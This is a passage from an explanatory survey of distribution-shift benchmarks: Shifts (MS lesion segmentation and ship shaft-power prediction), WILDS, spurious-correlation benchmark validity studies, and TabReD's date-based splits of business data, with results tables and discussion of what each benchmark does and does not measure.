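The "Best" scans seem to come from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, not the Dutch town of Best. *Longitudinal multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation data resource*, which describes the original collection, lists the hospital as the source. The label may have come from the scanner's manufacturer, Philips, which has its medical headquarters in Best. The collection's public training data cover five patients with an average of 4.4 scans each, so the 33 training scans in Shifts probably show fewer than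 33 people.

### Adjusting the score for lesion volume

Researchers usually score this task with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's lesion voxels and the annotators'. With TP for lesion voxels found, FP for healthy voxels wrongly marked and FN for lesion voxels missed,

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Patients with more lesion tissue tend to get higher Dice scores. For example, a model might find 80% of the lesion voxels in two scans of a million voxels each, and wrongly mark 500 healthy voxels in each scan. Dice is then 1,600 / 2,300, or 70%, for a patient with 1,000 lesion voxels and 16,000 / 18,500, or 86%, for a patient with 10,000. The model did equally well on both scans, but the 500 false positives lower Dice less when the lesion volume is larger.

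The normalised version, nDSC, multiplies FP by a factor k for each patient:

k = (0.999 / 0.001) × (lesion voxels / healthy voxels)

The 0.001 is a reference value, roughly the average share of lesion voxels in a scan. For the first patient, k is 1, so the score stays at 70%. For the second, k is about 10, so the 500 false alarms count as 5,045 and the score falls to 69%.

This correction matters because Lausanne's patients averaged 3.3 millilitres of lesions, compared with 10.0 in the in-domain evaluation scans. A single U-Net, the standard network for this kind of task, lost 14.7 points of Dice between the two sets but only 11.8 points of nDSC. The correction is incomplete, since the correlation between score and lesion volume in Ljubljana fell only from 0.57 to 0.46.

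### How much of the drop comes from the shift

The best baseline was an ensemble of five UNETR models, which replace part of the U-Net with a Transformer. Its nDSC fell from 71.4% on in-domain scans to 59.5% on scans from Lausanne.

| Model | nDSC, in-domain | nDSC, Lausanne | R-AUC, in-domain | R-AUC, Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single U-Net | 67.6% | 55.8% | 2.77 | 9.87 |
| U-Net ensemble | 68.9% | 57.5% | 1.76 | 7.40 |
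| Single UNETR | 69.3% | 56.8% | 1.95 | 6.47 |
| UNETR ensemble | 71.4% | 59.5% | 0.63 | 2.88 |

A new hospital does not always cause such a drop. The team trained five U-Net ensembles, each on all but one of the five public sites, and picked the held-out site with the largest drop as the shifted development set.

| Site left out | nDSC on the other sites | nDSC on the site left out |
|---|---|---|
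| Rennes | 68.0% | 72.5% |
| Bordeaux | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| Lyon | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| "Best" | 66.7% | 58.4% |
| Ljubljana | 68.9% | 50.9% |

The ensembles did better on each unseen French hospital than on the sites they had trained on. All three French hospitals belong to one earlier collection, so a model trained on two of them had already seen how lesions were marked in that collection. Performance dropped sharply only when the whole collection was new. The benchmark therefore shows how bad a change of site can be, but its 12-point drop is a poor guide to what happens at a typical new hospital.

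Some of the Ljubljana drop is also due to harder scans. An ensemble trained only on Ljubljana data scored 57.0% there but 66.2% in Rennes. Training on local data closed about 6 points of the 18-point gap between Ljubljana and the other sites. Disagreement among annotators is unlikely to explain the rest, because annotators agreed with one another more in Ljubljana than in the other two public collections.

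The same Ljubljana-only ensemble scored 62.1% in Lausanne, nearly five points above the U-Net ensemble trained on the four in-domain sites. So the choice of training data accounts for at least that much of the Lausanne drop. The Ljubljana-only ensemble may have done better because Ljubljana and Lausanne used the same scanner model.

### Worse labels and a better R-AUC

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training, in this case half of them. Developers normally switch them all back on for use. A dropout ensemble instead leaves dropout on and runs the same network several times, so that the runs can disagree. In Ljubljana this made the labels worse and R-AUC better:

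| U-Net, tested on Ljubljana | nDSC (higher is better) | R-AUC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with dropout, run once with all units on | 48.4% | 8.76 |
| Trained with dropout, five runs with dropout on | 44.7% | 6.77 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary U-Nets | 50.9% | 4.66 |

Both results can be true because R-AUC also depends on how well the uncertainty estimates rank the errors. The dropout ensemble makes more errors, but its uncertainty estimates identify them better. A single run ranks voxels by the uncertainty of its own prediction, so it cannot flag a high-confidence error. Disagreement among five runs can reveal such an error. However, the ensemble of ordinary U-Nets beats both dropout versions on both measures, so the result doesn't support using dropout.

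Voxel scores also may not reflect how many lesions a model misses. The team counted a lesion as found only if the predicted and true shapes overlapped by more than half of their combined volume. By that strict test, the UNETR ensemble's F1 score fell from 35.6% in-domain to 18.9% in Lausanne, a much steeper relative drop than in nDSC.

### One ship over several years

DeepSea, a company whose software plans fuel-saving routes, supplied minute-by-minute readings from one cargo ship. The model predicts the power at the ship's propeller shaft, which can be converted to fuel use with an engine model. Its inputs include speed through the water, draft (how deep the ship sits), wind, waves, currents and the time since the last dry-dock cleaning.

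| Part | Rows | Wind speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 530,706 | Up to 19 knots | First 39.4 months after cleaning |
| In-domain development | 18,368 | Same as training | Same as training |
| In-domain evaluation | 47,227 | Same as training | Same as training |
| Shifted development | 18,368 | 19 to 26 knots | A later period of 6.6 months |
| Shifted evaluation | 47,227 | 19 to 40 knots | The last 18 months |

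The team gives the total span as four years, though these periods add up to more than five.

Stronger wind is mainly covariate shift, though it is also a proxy for rough seas that the sensors do not fully capture. Time brings concept shift, because marine growth builds up on the hull and increases drag, so the ship needs more power to hold the same speed in the same weather. The model's inputs include the time since the ship was last cleaned, but the training data has no examples beyond 39 months, and growth does not build up at a predictable rate.

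Sensor drift has a similar effect. If the speed sensor drifts until it reads 14 knots when the ship is doing 14.5, the ship will use about 11% more power at the same recorded speed, because power rises roughly with the cube of speed.

All the shifted rows are both windier and later than the training rows, so the partition cannot separate the effect of wind from the effect of time, just as the weather task cannot separate climate from season. A synthetic copy of the data helps somewhat. The team kept the ship's real inputs but replaced the measured power with the output of a physics model, which adds up the resistance from water, wind, waves and a standard pattern of hull growth. They then added noise to imitate imperfect sensors.

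For the ensemble that did best on real data, RMSE rose from 1243 to 1895 kW on the real data but only from 1069 to 1104 kW on the synthetic copy, which was partitioned the same way. The noise added to the synthetic data makes its errors look steadier than they are, but it does not account for the difference. Such noise adds to mean squared error without changing how much it rises, and mean squared error rose 27 times as much on the real data. Most of the increase in error on the real data therefore probably comes from what the physics model leaves out, such as sensor drift, irregular hull growth and unmeasured sea conditions.

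### When the symbolic model wins

The team compared ordinary neural networks with DeepSea's symbolic model, a network with known physics built in, including the cubic relation between speed and power. The ordinary networks included variational ones, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight.

They also built a generalisation set of 2.5 million synthetic rows. For each row, they drew every input independently and uniformly from a fixed range, such as 5 to 23 knots for speed and 0 to 6 metres for waves. The set covers all combinations of conditions, including ones a real ship would avoid.

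| Ensemble of ten models (RMSE in kW) | Real, in-domain | Real, shifted | Synthetic copy, shifted | Synthetic, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 1243 | 1895 | 1104 | 1446 |
| Ordinary neural | 1264 | 1928 | 1099 | 1427 |
| Symbolic | 1393 | 2341 | 1133 | 1204 |

The symbolic ensemble performed worst on the real data, both in-domain and shifted, and its error grew most under the shift. But it performed best by a wide margin on the generalisation set.

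The likely reason is that captains slow down in storms. High speed and high waves hardly ever occur together in the logs, so a neural network can confuse their effects and still predict logged voyages well. Held-out data from the same ship cannot reveal the mistake, even when the voyages are windier and later, because they contain the same correlation. The generalisation set removes that correlation, and the symbolic model predicts better on it because its built-in physics limits how it can combine speed and weather.

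The generalisation set somewhat favours the symbolic model, since both rest on similar physics. But physics-based answers alone do not explain the reversal, because the symbolic ensemble also came last on the synthetic copy, which used the same physics model. The result also depends on the measure. The symbolic ensemble had the largest average percentage error on the generalisation set, 27% against 21% for the ordinary neural ensemble, which suggests that it does badly when the engine delivers little power.

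For forecasting fuel use on ordinary voyages, the real data are the better guide, since many of the synthetic combinations will never occur. The synthetic data are the better guide for route planning, because the planning software searches through every possible speed and route for the one with the lowest predicted fuel use. If a model badly underestimates the power needed at high speed in a storm, the software may choose a route that takes the ship through a storm at high speed.

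Good uncertainty estimates could reduce this danger. On the generalisation set, the ordinary neural ensemble made larger errors than the symbolic one but had a better R-AUC, 4.20 against 4.41.

### Use of the data in 2025 and 2026

By July 2026, Shifts Grand Challenge, the site that runs the hidden tests, listed 282 participants, with 136 submissions for the lesion task and 57 for the ship task. Researchers working outside the challenge have had to use the public data. In *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained networks that add learned random noise at every layer and average several runs. They tested on the ship task's shifted development data because the evaluation data are private.

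With all the real training data, the noise cut mean squared error by 22% in a network with four layers of 100 units, and by 38% in one with four layers of 400. The larger gain partly reflects a weak baseline, since without noise the bigger network's error was 60% higher than the smaller one's. Hao and colleagues measured error but not uncertainty, and Shifts was built to measure both.

The Shifts task uses data from only one ship, so it cannot show whether a method works on another. Newer shipping studies help by using data from other vessels. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Vessel Shaft Power and Fuel Consumption Prediction* (2026) uses logs from five cargo ships. *FuelCast* (2025), a benchmark with data from three vessels, found fairly consistent performance across them, but it used only standard error measures and did not test uncertainty in detail.

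### Can anyone act on the uncertainty?

The Shifts team concedes that any fixed benchmark covers only a sample of possible shifts, so a model may do well on it by luck and still fail in deployment. They put more trust in findings that recur across tasks. One such finding is that combining separately trained models into an ensemble improved R-AUC on the weather, lesion and ship tasks.

They also concede that the benchmark does not test whether anyone can use the uncertainty to prevent harm. They do not know how best to show doctors the uncertainty of individual voxels without distracting them, or how to judge a clinical trial of such a display. R-AUC assumes that an expert corrects voxels one by one, but correcting even the most uncertain 1% of a million voxels would take 10,000 corrections. Many of these would matter little, because uncertainty is highest at the borders of lesions, as an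 example in Shifts Grand Challenge's *Track 1* shows.

In *Structural-Based Uncertainty in Deep Learning Across Anatomical Scales*, Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2023) measure how much the members of an ensemble disagree about a whole lesion or a whole patient's scan, which is closer to what doctors make decisions about. On 444 scans, including the Shifts data and 162 from Basel, these measures identified errors better than averages of voxel uncertainty did. A hospital could use the patient scores to choose which scans need a second reading. The lesion scores are less complete, because a lesion that the model misses altogether gets no score. Molchanova and colleagues tested how well uncertainty corresponds to error, and whether these scores would help doctors make better decisions remains an open question.

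For ships, one practical decision is how much spare fuel to carry. That depends on the size of the model's stated uncertainty, which R-AUC does not measure, and on the error over a whole voyage. If a fouled hull makes the model underestimate power every minute, the errors add up instead of cancelling out, and a score based on separate one-minute predictions does not show their total.

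## WILDS, and whether shift benchmarks agree with one another

Shifts covers a few tasks in depth and scores accuracy and uncertainty. WILDS scores only predictions, but its ten datasets let researchers check whether a training method that helps with one shift also helps with another. Koh and colleagues built it because many papers were testing robustness on artificial shifts, such as recoloured digits, or on mismatched collections, such as cartoons for training and photographs for testing.

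### Ten datasets and two kinds of shift

A dataset qualified for WILDS if ordinary models did much worse on the shifted data, if the split matched a real use, and if the training data contained information that could help a method handle the shift. To meet the last condition, WILDS labels every training example with its domain, such as the hospital that a tissue slide came from. A method can use these labels to look for features that work in every training hospital and may therefore work in a new one. Shifts omits such labels. Koh and colleagues include them because no model can cope with arbitrary shifts, so a useful benchmark has to be solvable. They concede that some labels, such as demographic ones, can be hard to obtain.

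Five of the ten WILDS datasets test models on domains that are absent from the training data. One, a collection of online comments, tests them on groups that are present but rare. A model's score on that dataset is its result for the group it handles worst, so it can't make up for failing a small group by doing well on a large one. The other four datasets combine both kinds of shift.

| What the model predicts | Domains | Score | In-domain | Shifted |
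|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in a photograph | Cameras | F1 averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumour in a tissue slide | Hospitals | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Laboratory results for a molecule | Molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Wheat heads in a photograph | Places and times | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
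| Whether a comment is toxic | Groups mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Land use in a satellite image | Years and regions | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Wealth from a satellite image | Countries, urban or rural | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Stars given in a review | Reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Next token in a program | Code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

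These results come from ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data and ignores the domain labels. Koh and colleagues left out datasets on which scores did not fall much, so the results don't show that distribution shift usually does this much harm. They rejected several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews for this reason, as well as the driving images described earlier.

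### Wildlife cameras, tumour slides and satellite images

Ecologists leave motion-triggered cameras in the wild and use models to identify the animals. The wildlife dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, with 243 cameras randomly assigned to training, 32 to development and 48 to testing. The in-domain test uses photographs that the training cameras took on other days. Each camera has its own background and mix of species, so a model can learn to associate a species with a place, which doesn't help it identify animals at a new camera.

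The main score is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. It fell from 47.0 to 31.0, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Accuracy fell less partly because about a third of the photographs contain no animal, and a model can get many of those right without recognising any rare species. The results also depend on which cameras are used. On the 32 development cameras, which were also new to the model, F1 was 37.4, higher than on the test cameras, but accuracy was lower at 62.7%.

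For the tumour dataset, Koh and colleagues cut 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, into about 450,000 small patches. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and the test hospital is the one whose patches looked most unusual. Models trained on three hospitals reached 93.2% accuracy on other patches from those hospitals, 84.9% at the development hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. The 93.2% figure is generous because those patches come from slides the models had partly seen in training. Accuracy at the test hospital also varied a lot across ten runs that differed only in random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

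In the WILDS satellite dataset, models classify images into 62 kinds of building and land use. They train on images from before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 or later. TabReD, a benchmark of business data, also splits by date. The WILDS score is the model's accuracy in whichever of five world regions it does worst. One model scored 55.3% on later images of the Americas and 32.8% on later images of Africa. This gap did not appear on images from the training years, so comparing regions without testing on later images would have missed it.

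### Checking that the shift causes the drop

Performance can also drop because the test data is harder. Koh and colleagues control for this where they can, as with the wheat images earlier, by adding some data from the test domains to the training set and testing on the rest.

In the WILDS tumour dataset, moving a single slide from the test hospital into the training set raised accuracy on that hospital's other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%. Both models were tested on the same nine slides, so the original model lost at least some of its accuracy because it had seen nothing from that hospital. A larger sample might have closed more of the gap.

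For satellite images, the control reduces the estimated drop in worst-region accuracy from about 25 points to 16. The first estimate starts from the 57.4% accuracy on images from the training years. The second starts from the 48.6% that a model trained on both early and late images scored on the late ones. The 9-point difference between them may reflect the later images being harder, although a model that has to fit both periods may also do slightly worse on the later one than a model trained only on that period.

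This control matters less for the wildlife dataset, because random assignment should make the test cameras about as hard as the training cameras. For comments and reviews, the in-domain figure is the overall average, so those gaps may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

In one case the check ruled out distribution shift as the cause of uneven accuracy. Koh and colleagues considered a dataset of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The task was to predict whether each person had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between places, but models trained specifically on the groups with the worst results did no better for them. The data for those groups were probably noisier, perhaps because of biased policing. Koh and colleagues left the dataset out of WILDS.

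### Robust methods against ordinary training

Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with three methods that use domain labels. Two of them, CORAL (which matches features across domains) and Group DRO (which focuses on the worst-performing domain), came up earlier with the Shifts weather data. The third, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains.

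| Shifted score | Wildlife | Tumours | Satellite | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.0 | 70.3 | 32.3 | 56.0 |
| CORAL | 32.8 | 59.5 | 31.7 | 65.6 |
| IRM | 15.1 | 64.2 | 30.0 | 66.3 |
| Group DRO | 23.9 | 68.4 | 30.8 | 70.0 |

The methods clearly helped only on the comments dataset, where the problem was a rare group rather than an unseen domain. Even there, CORAL and IRM improved mainly because their implementation sampled the rare group more often.

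The comparison slightly favours ordinary training, because Koh and colleagues tuned most settings for it and reused them for the other methods. But they did tune the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties. On the tumour slides, they selected the weakest penalty they tried for both methods, which is the closest to ordinary training.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) also found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of the nine methods it compared. It used DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that includes shifts of style, such as photographs to sketches. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the gains in earlier papers largely to inconsistent evaluation. DomainBed and WILDS differ, however, on which data is best for choosing between trained models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better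 results on shifted data when they chose with in-domain data. On the WILDS tumour slides, choosing with data from the development hospital gave 70.3%, against 65.8% with in-domain data.

The failures may occur partly because matching features across the training domains can remove useful information. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) found in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that this matching made the features worse for tumour slides from unseen hospitals.

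The size of the shift also affects which method ranks first. In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) sorted photographs by context, such as cats near a sink or dogs on a shelf. They kept the test photographs fixed and chose training photographs from increasingly distant contexts. Ordinary training came first on all four tasks when the shift was smallest but on none when it was largest, where three other methods took first place. IRM and Group DRO both beat ordinary training on all four tasks at the largest shift, though sometimes by only one or two points. One test has just 129 images, so margins that small mean little.

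*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports similar results for the older methods, with IRM and ordinary training within half a point of each other on three DomainBed datasets. Its new method gains 2 to 4 points.

### Large pretrained models

The WILDS baselines are small networks by current standards. Most newer work on these benchmarks starts from large pretrained models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection...*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on half the classes in the wildlife and satellite datasets.

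| CLIP accuracy | Wildlife, training cameras | Wildlife, new cameras | Satellite, training years | Satellite, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without further training | 7.6% | 14.7% | 20.1% | 22.6% |
| After tuning on 16 examples per class (LoCoOp) | 45.4% | 43.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% |

The drop has nearly disappeared, but accuracy is low. Without further training, CLIP has learned nothing specific to the training cameras, so it has no special advantage on their images that it could lose on images from other cameras. These scores can't be compared directly with those of Koh and colleagues, who used all the classes and different measures. They are also weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, since CLIP dates from 2021.

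More tuning can bring the drop back. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, write that training CLIP further on ImageNet improves its accuracy there but can reduce it on shifted images. They found that existing remedies worked for only some versions of CLIP.

It is also hard to know which domains are new to a model trained on much of the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested how much this matters by training CLIP only on natural images or only on renditions such as drawings. Performance on the other kind fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet, so training on both accounted for much of CLIP's apparent robustness. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* raises the possibility that stronger pretraining also explains the recent dramatic improvement in benchmark results.

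WILDS partly allows for this by keeping a separate leaderboard for submissions that use outside data. Its second version added unlabelled data to eight datasets. According to the WILDS website, the labelled data and measures did not change, so older results remain comparable.

### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary training may do well on these benchmarks because in-domain and shifted accuracy often rise together. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted shifted accuracy against in-domain accuracy for many models and found that the points often lay close to a line. The pattern held across network designs, hyperparameters, amounts of data and lengths of training. It was strong for the wildlife and satellite datasets in WILDS and for variants of ImageNet. Effective robustness, described earlier, is how far a model lies above such a line.

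Where in-domain and shifted accuracy are closely correlated, a developer can improve the shifted score just by building a better model for the in-domain data. But Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation for some synthetic corruptions and for the tumour slides. On those slides, Koh and colleagues got 98.7% in-domain accuracy when they chose settings on in-domain patches and 93.2% when they chose them on the development hospital, but the in-domain choice did worse at the test hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines noisy data as another reason the correlation can fail.

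### Do these benchmarks test for shortcuts?

Many robustness methods aim to stop models from relying on spurious correlations, patterns that help on the training data but fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark where accuracy is on the line is a poor test of whether a method prevents this reliance.

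Suppose a "shape" model uses only the animal in a photograph and is right 85% of the time everywhere. A "background" model uses only the ground, which matches the animal in 95% of the in-domain photographs. If the ground still matches in 90% of the shifted photographs, the background model scores higher both in-domain (95% to 85%) and under shift (90% to 85%). In-domain and shifted accuracy then rise together, and the model that relies on the shortcut ranks first. If the ground matches in only 30% of the shifted photographs, the background model falls to 30% and the shape model scores higher under shift, so only this second benchmark can show the value of ignoring the background.

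*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper, gives the general condition that the spurious correlation must reverse in the shifted data, or its signal must become much weaker relative to the noise. Salaudeen and colleagues show that benchmarks meeting their conditions should not have a strong positive correlation between in-domain and shifted accuracy, but most leading benchmarks have one.

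On the wildlife and satellite datasets, IRM may have failed because relying on shortcuts did not hurt performance enough under the shift, in which case the result is weak evidence of how well IRM removes them. The datasets are still useful for their original purpose, such as estimating how a model will do at new cameras. Koh and colleagues welcome methods that improve both in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores, and ask developers to report both so that readers can tell general improvement from robustness.

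There is another explanation for the failures. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that robust methods work best when the shortcut is simple and changes strongly between domains, like the colour of a digit. Shifts such as those in DomainBed are subtler and may give the methods too little to learn from. A benchmark could therefore meet the condition of Salaudeen and colleagues and still defeat every current method. Even with coloured digits, the methods mattered less as data increased:

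| Accuracy on shifted coloured digits | 500 training examples | 2,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69% | 90% |
| IRM | 72% | 91% |
| Reference model without colour | 82% | 93% |

Researchers have also often read accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply that the line can result from averaging over very different examples. They searched the shifted test sets of widely used benchmarks for subsets on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. They report that such subsets sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Because such a search might find some examples by chance, it matters that those in each subset also shared recognisable features. If the finding holds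 up, some existing benchmarks already contain the examples needed to test for harmful spurious correlations, but a single average score hides the failures.

### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Even benchmarks designed to test for shortcuts rank methods differently. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published scores for 22 methods. Scores on Waterbirds, which places birds on misleading backgrounds, correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA, where hair colour is linked to gender in photographs of faces. They correlated negatively with scores on NICO++, which shows objects in varied settings. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. A ceiling effect does not explain this difference, since the methods' scores were about equally spread out on both benchmarks.

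Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement within WILDS. Across the four training methods in the earlier table, wildlife scores have a correlation of 0.94 with satellite scores, −0.07 with tumour scores and −0.46 with comment scores. Four methods are too few for precise correlations, but a developer who picked a method from the wildlife results alone would choose CORAL, which came last on the tumours.

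They propose three tests of whether a benchmark measures resistance to shortcuts. First, ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, because otherwise there is no problem to fix. Second, different methods should get different scores. Third, the benchmark should agree more with benchmarks that pose a similar problem than with those that pose a different one, a property called convergent validity.

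To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of the difficulty comes from the shortcut. They train one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct answers in the worst group:

K = log (probability from the reweighted model / probability from the ordinary model)

If the reweighted model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the ordinary model gives it 0.2, K is log 3, or about 1.1. A value near zero means discouraging the shortcut makes little difference.

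| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments (source of the WILDS comments) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (altered backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

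The last column shows how much the correlation with other benchmarks falls for each point of difference in K. ImageNetBG fails all three tests, and MultiNLI fails the last. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so shortcuts are not its main difficulty, and it is unsurprising that it disagrees with Waterbirds.

Applying the tests takes some judgement, since MetaShift passes with a spread across methods of 3.0 points and ImageNetBG fails with 2.2. Agreement between benchmarks is also weak evidence that they are valid, because benchmarks with the same flaw would agree. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their tests need group labels, which many datasets lack.

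They advise calculating K for a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This rule gave the best choice, or tied for best, on five of eight datasets. The gains were small, though, and on MetaShift the rule led to a method that scored 72.3%, while the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks scored 80.0%. Across all eight datasets, the rule's mean score was 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for choosing by average score over valid benchmarks and 71.5% for choosing by average score over all benchmarks. Dropping invalid benchmarks therefore seems at least as useful as finding the closest one.

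Rankings also change when the task is to detect unfamiliar classes. Noda and colleagues tested nine ways of using CLIP for this. NegPrompt, which learns descriptions of what an image does not show, ranked first on a benchmark made from ImageNet and last on the wildlife photographs.

Disagreement between benchmarks matters less if no single method is expected to do best on all of them. Koh and colleagues leave open whether any general-purpose method can do well on all ten WILDS datasets, and say that a large improvement on one type of shift would still be a substantial advance. But a developer then needs evidence from a shift that resembles the one the system will face.

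### What a result covers

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the conditions of use are part of a claim about a deployed system, because they define the population to which the claim applies. If a company tests a self-driving car on certain roads, in certain weather and traffic, the results support claims about those conditions, and the company needs more evidence to make claims about others.

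Even within the Netherlands, the same models scored 84.9% at one new hospital in the tumour dataset and 70.3% at another. Each figure comes from ten slides, and neither is a reliable estimate for a third hospital.

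## TabReD: business data split by date

Every model in use receives data from after its training period, even if none of it comes from a new hospital or camera. A fair test therefore trains the model on earlier records and scores it on later ones. Many researchers who work with tabular data instead split the records at random. This mistake, a form of data leakage, puts records from the test period into the training data, so the model can use information that nobody would have had at the time.

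Suppose a grocery service's deliveries slow down by two minutes a week, from 30 minutes in week 1 to 38 in week 5. Model A predicts the delivery time of the training order closest in date. Model B uses distance and traffic, and is always off by one minute. If the developer tests on random orders held out from all five weeks, the training set still includes orders from every week, so A makes no errors and beats B. If the developer instead trains on weeks 1 to 4 and tests on week 5, A predicts 36 minutes when the true time is 38, so B is more accurate.

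*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2025) looked for such problems in 100 datasets that researchers use to compare models for tables. It found leaks in 11. Another 53 might well drift over time, but only 15 datasets had the timestamps needed for a split by date. In one of the leaking datasets, the task is to predict whether Australian electricity prices will rise or fall. An earlier version of *TabReD* (2024) notes that with a random split, models that look up similar rows can get nearly 100% of the answers right on this dataset. The list also includes the in-domain part of the Shifts weather data.

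A random split is sometimes correct, though. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares two people who use the same payment records. One searches past transactions for unnoticed fraud, so her test cases come from the same period as her training cases and a random split suits her. The other wants to block fraudulent payments as they happen, so needs a split by date.

### Eight datasets from business

TabReD has eight datasets, all split by date. Four come from competitions on Kaggle, a website where companies post prediction problems. The other four come from machine-learning systems that Yandex Research says are in production at Yandex.

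| Dataset | What the model predicts | Source | Rows used | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sberbank Housing | Price of a property in Moscow | Kaggle | 28,000 | 392 |
| Ecom Offers | Whether a shopper redeems a discount | Kaggle | 160,000 | 119 |
| Homesite Insurance | Whether a customer buys a policy | Kaggle | 260,000 | 299 |
| HomeCredit Default | Whether a borrower defaults | Kaggle | 381,000 | 696 |
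| Cooking Time | How long a restaurant takes over an order | Yandex | 319,000 | 192 |
| Delivery ETA | When a grocery order arrives | Yandex | 350,000 | 223 |
| Maps Routing | Travel time by car | Yandex | 279,000 | 986 |
| Weather | Temperature | Yandex | 423,000 | 103 |

The largest datasets have up to 17 million rows, and Rubachev and colleagues sampled from them to make it practical to tune many models. The median number of features is 261, compared with 10 to 23 in the earlier benchmarks they examined. For the Kaggle data, they adapted feature code from competition forums and leading solutions. For the Yandex data, they used features that the working systems already computed, such as a restaurant's past cooking times.

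In each dataset, the training period comes first, followed by the validation period, which supplies the development data, and then the test period. The lengths of these periods vary greatly across datasets. Validation and testing together cover about two weeks around New Year 2024 for Cooking Time, but most of 2020 for HomeCredit Default.

### How the ranking changes

To test the effect of splitting by date, Rubachev and colleagues also split the same data at random, keeping the three parts the same sizes as before. They compared a plain neural network with several alternatives, including XGBoost, a decision-tree model like CatBoost; TabR, a retrieval model that looks up similar training rows and uses their answers; and number embeddings, which turn each numerical feature into a list of learned values before the network processes it.

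| Average improvement over a plain network | Random split | Split by date |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | +2.02% | +0.91% |
| Ensemble of networks with number embeddings | +0.96% | +1.28% |
| Ensemble of plain networks | +0.28% | +0.67% |
| Single network with number embeddings | +0.47% | +0.61% |
| TabR | +0.60% | −2.78% |

XGBoost leads clearly with a random split, but with a split by date, the ensemble of networks with embeddings overtakes it and TabR falls from third place to last. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that tree models may gain from leakage in random splits, and that retrieval works less well with a split by date because old rows become less useful for predicting new ones.

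These averages cover only eight datasets, so a single dataset can change them a lot. On the split by date, TabR's error was 12% higher than the plain network's for Moscow housing but 5% lower for weather. Factors other than drift also hurt TabR. When Rubachev and colleagues kept the split by date but cut each dataset to its 20 most important features, TabR beat the plain network by 1.09%. Irrelevant or overlapping features may make it harder for TabR to find rows that are similar in the ways that matter.

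Methods designed for distribution shift did not help. CORAL, trained with nine consecutive time periods as its domains, did no better than the plain network. Results were similar on the Shifts weather data and most of the WILDS datasets.

### Error over time

How error changes as the training data age depends on the dataset. Rubachev and colleagues tracked an ensemble's error through the validation and test periods, and used the spread of its predictions as a rough measure of shift. For home insurance and Moscow housing, error and spread both rose over time. For restaurant orders, error followed a cycle and was much higher at certain times of day.

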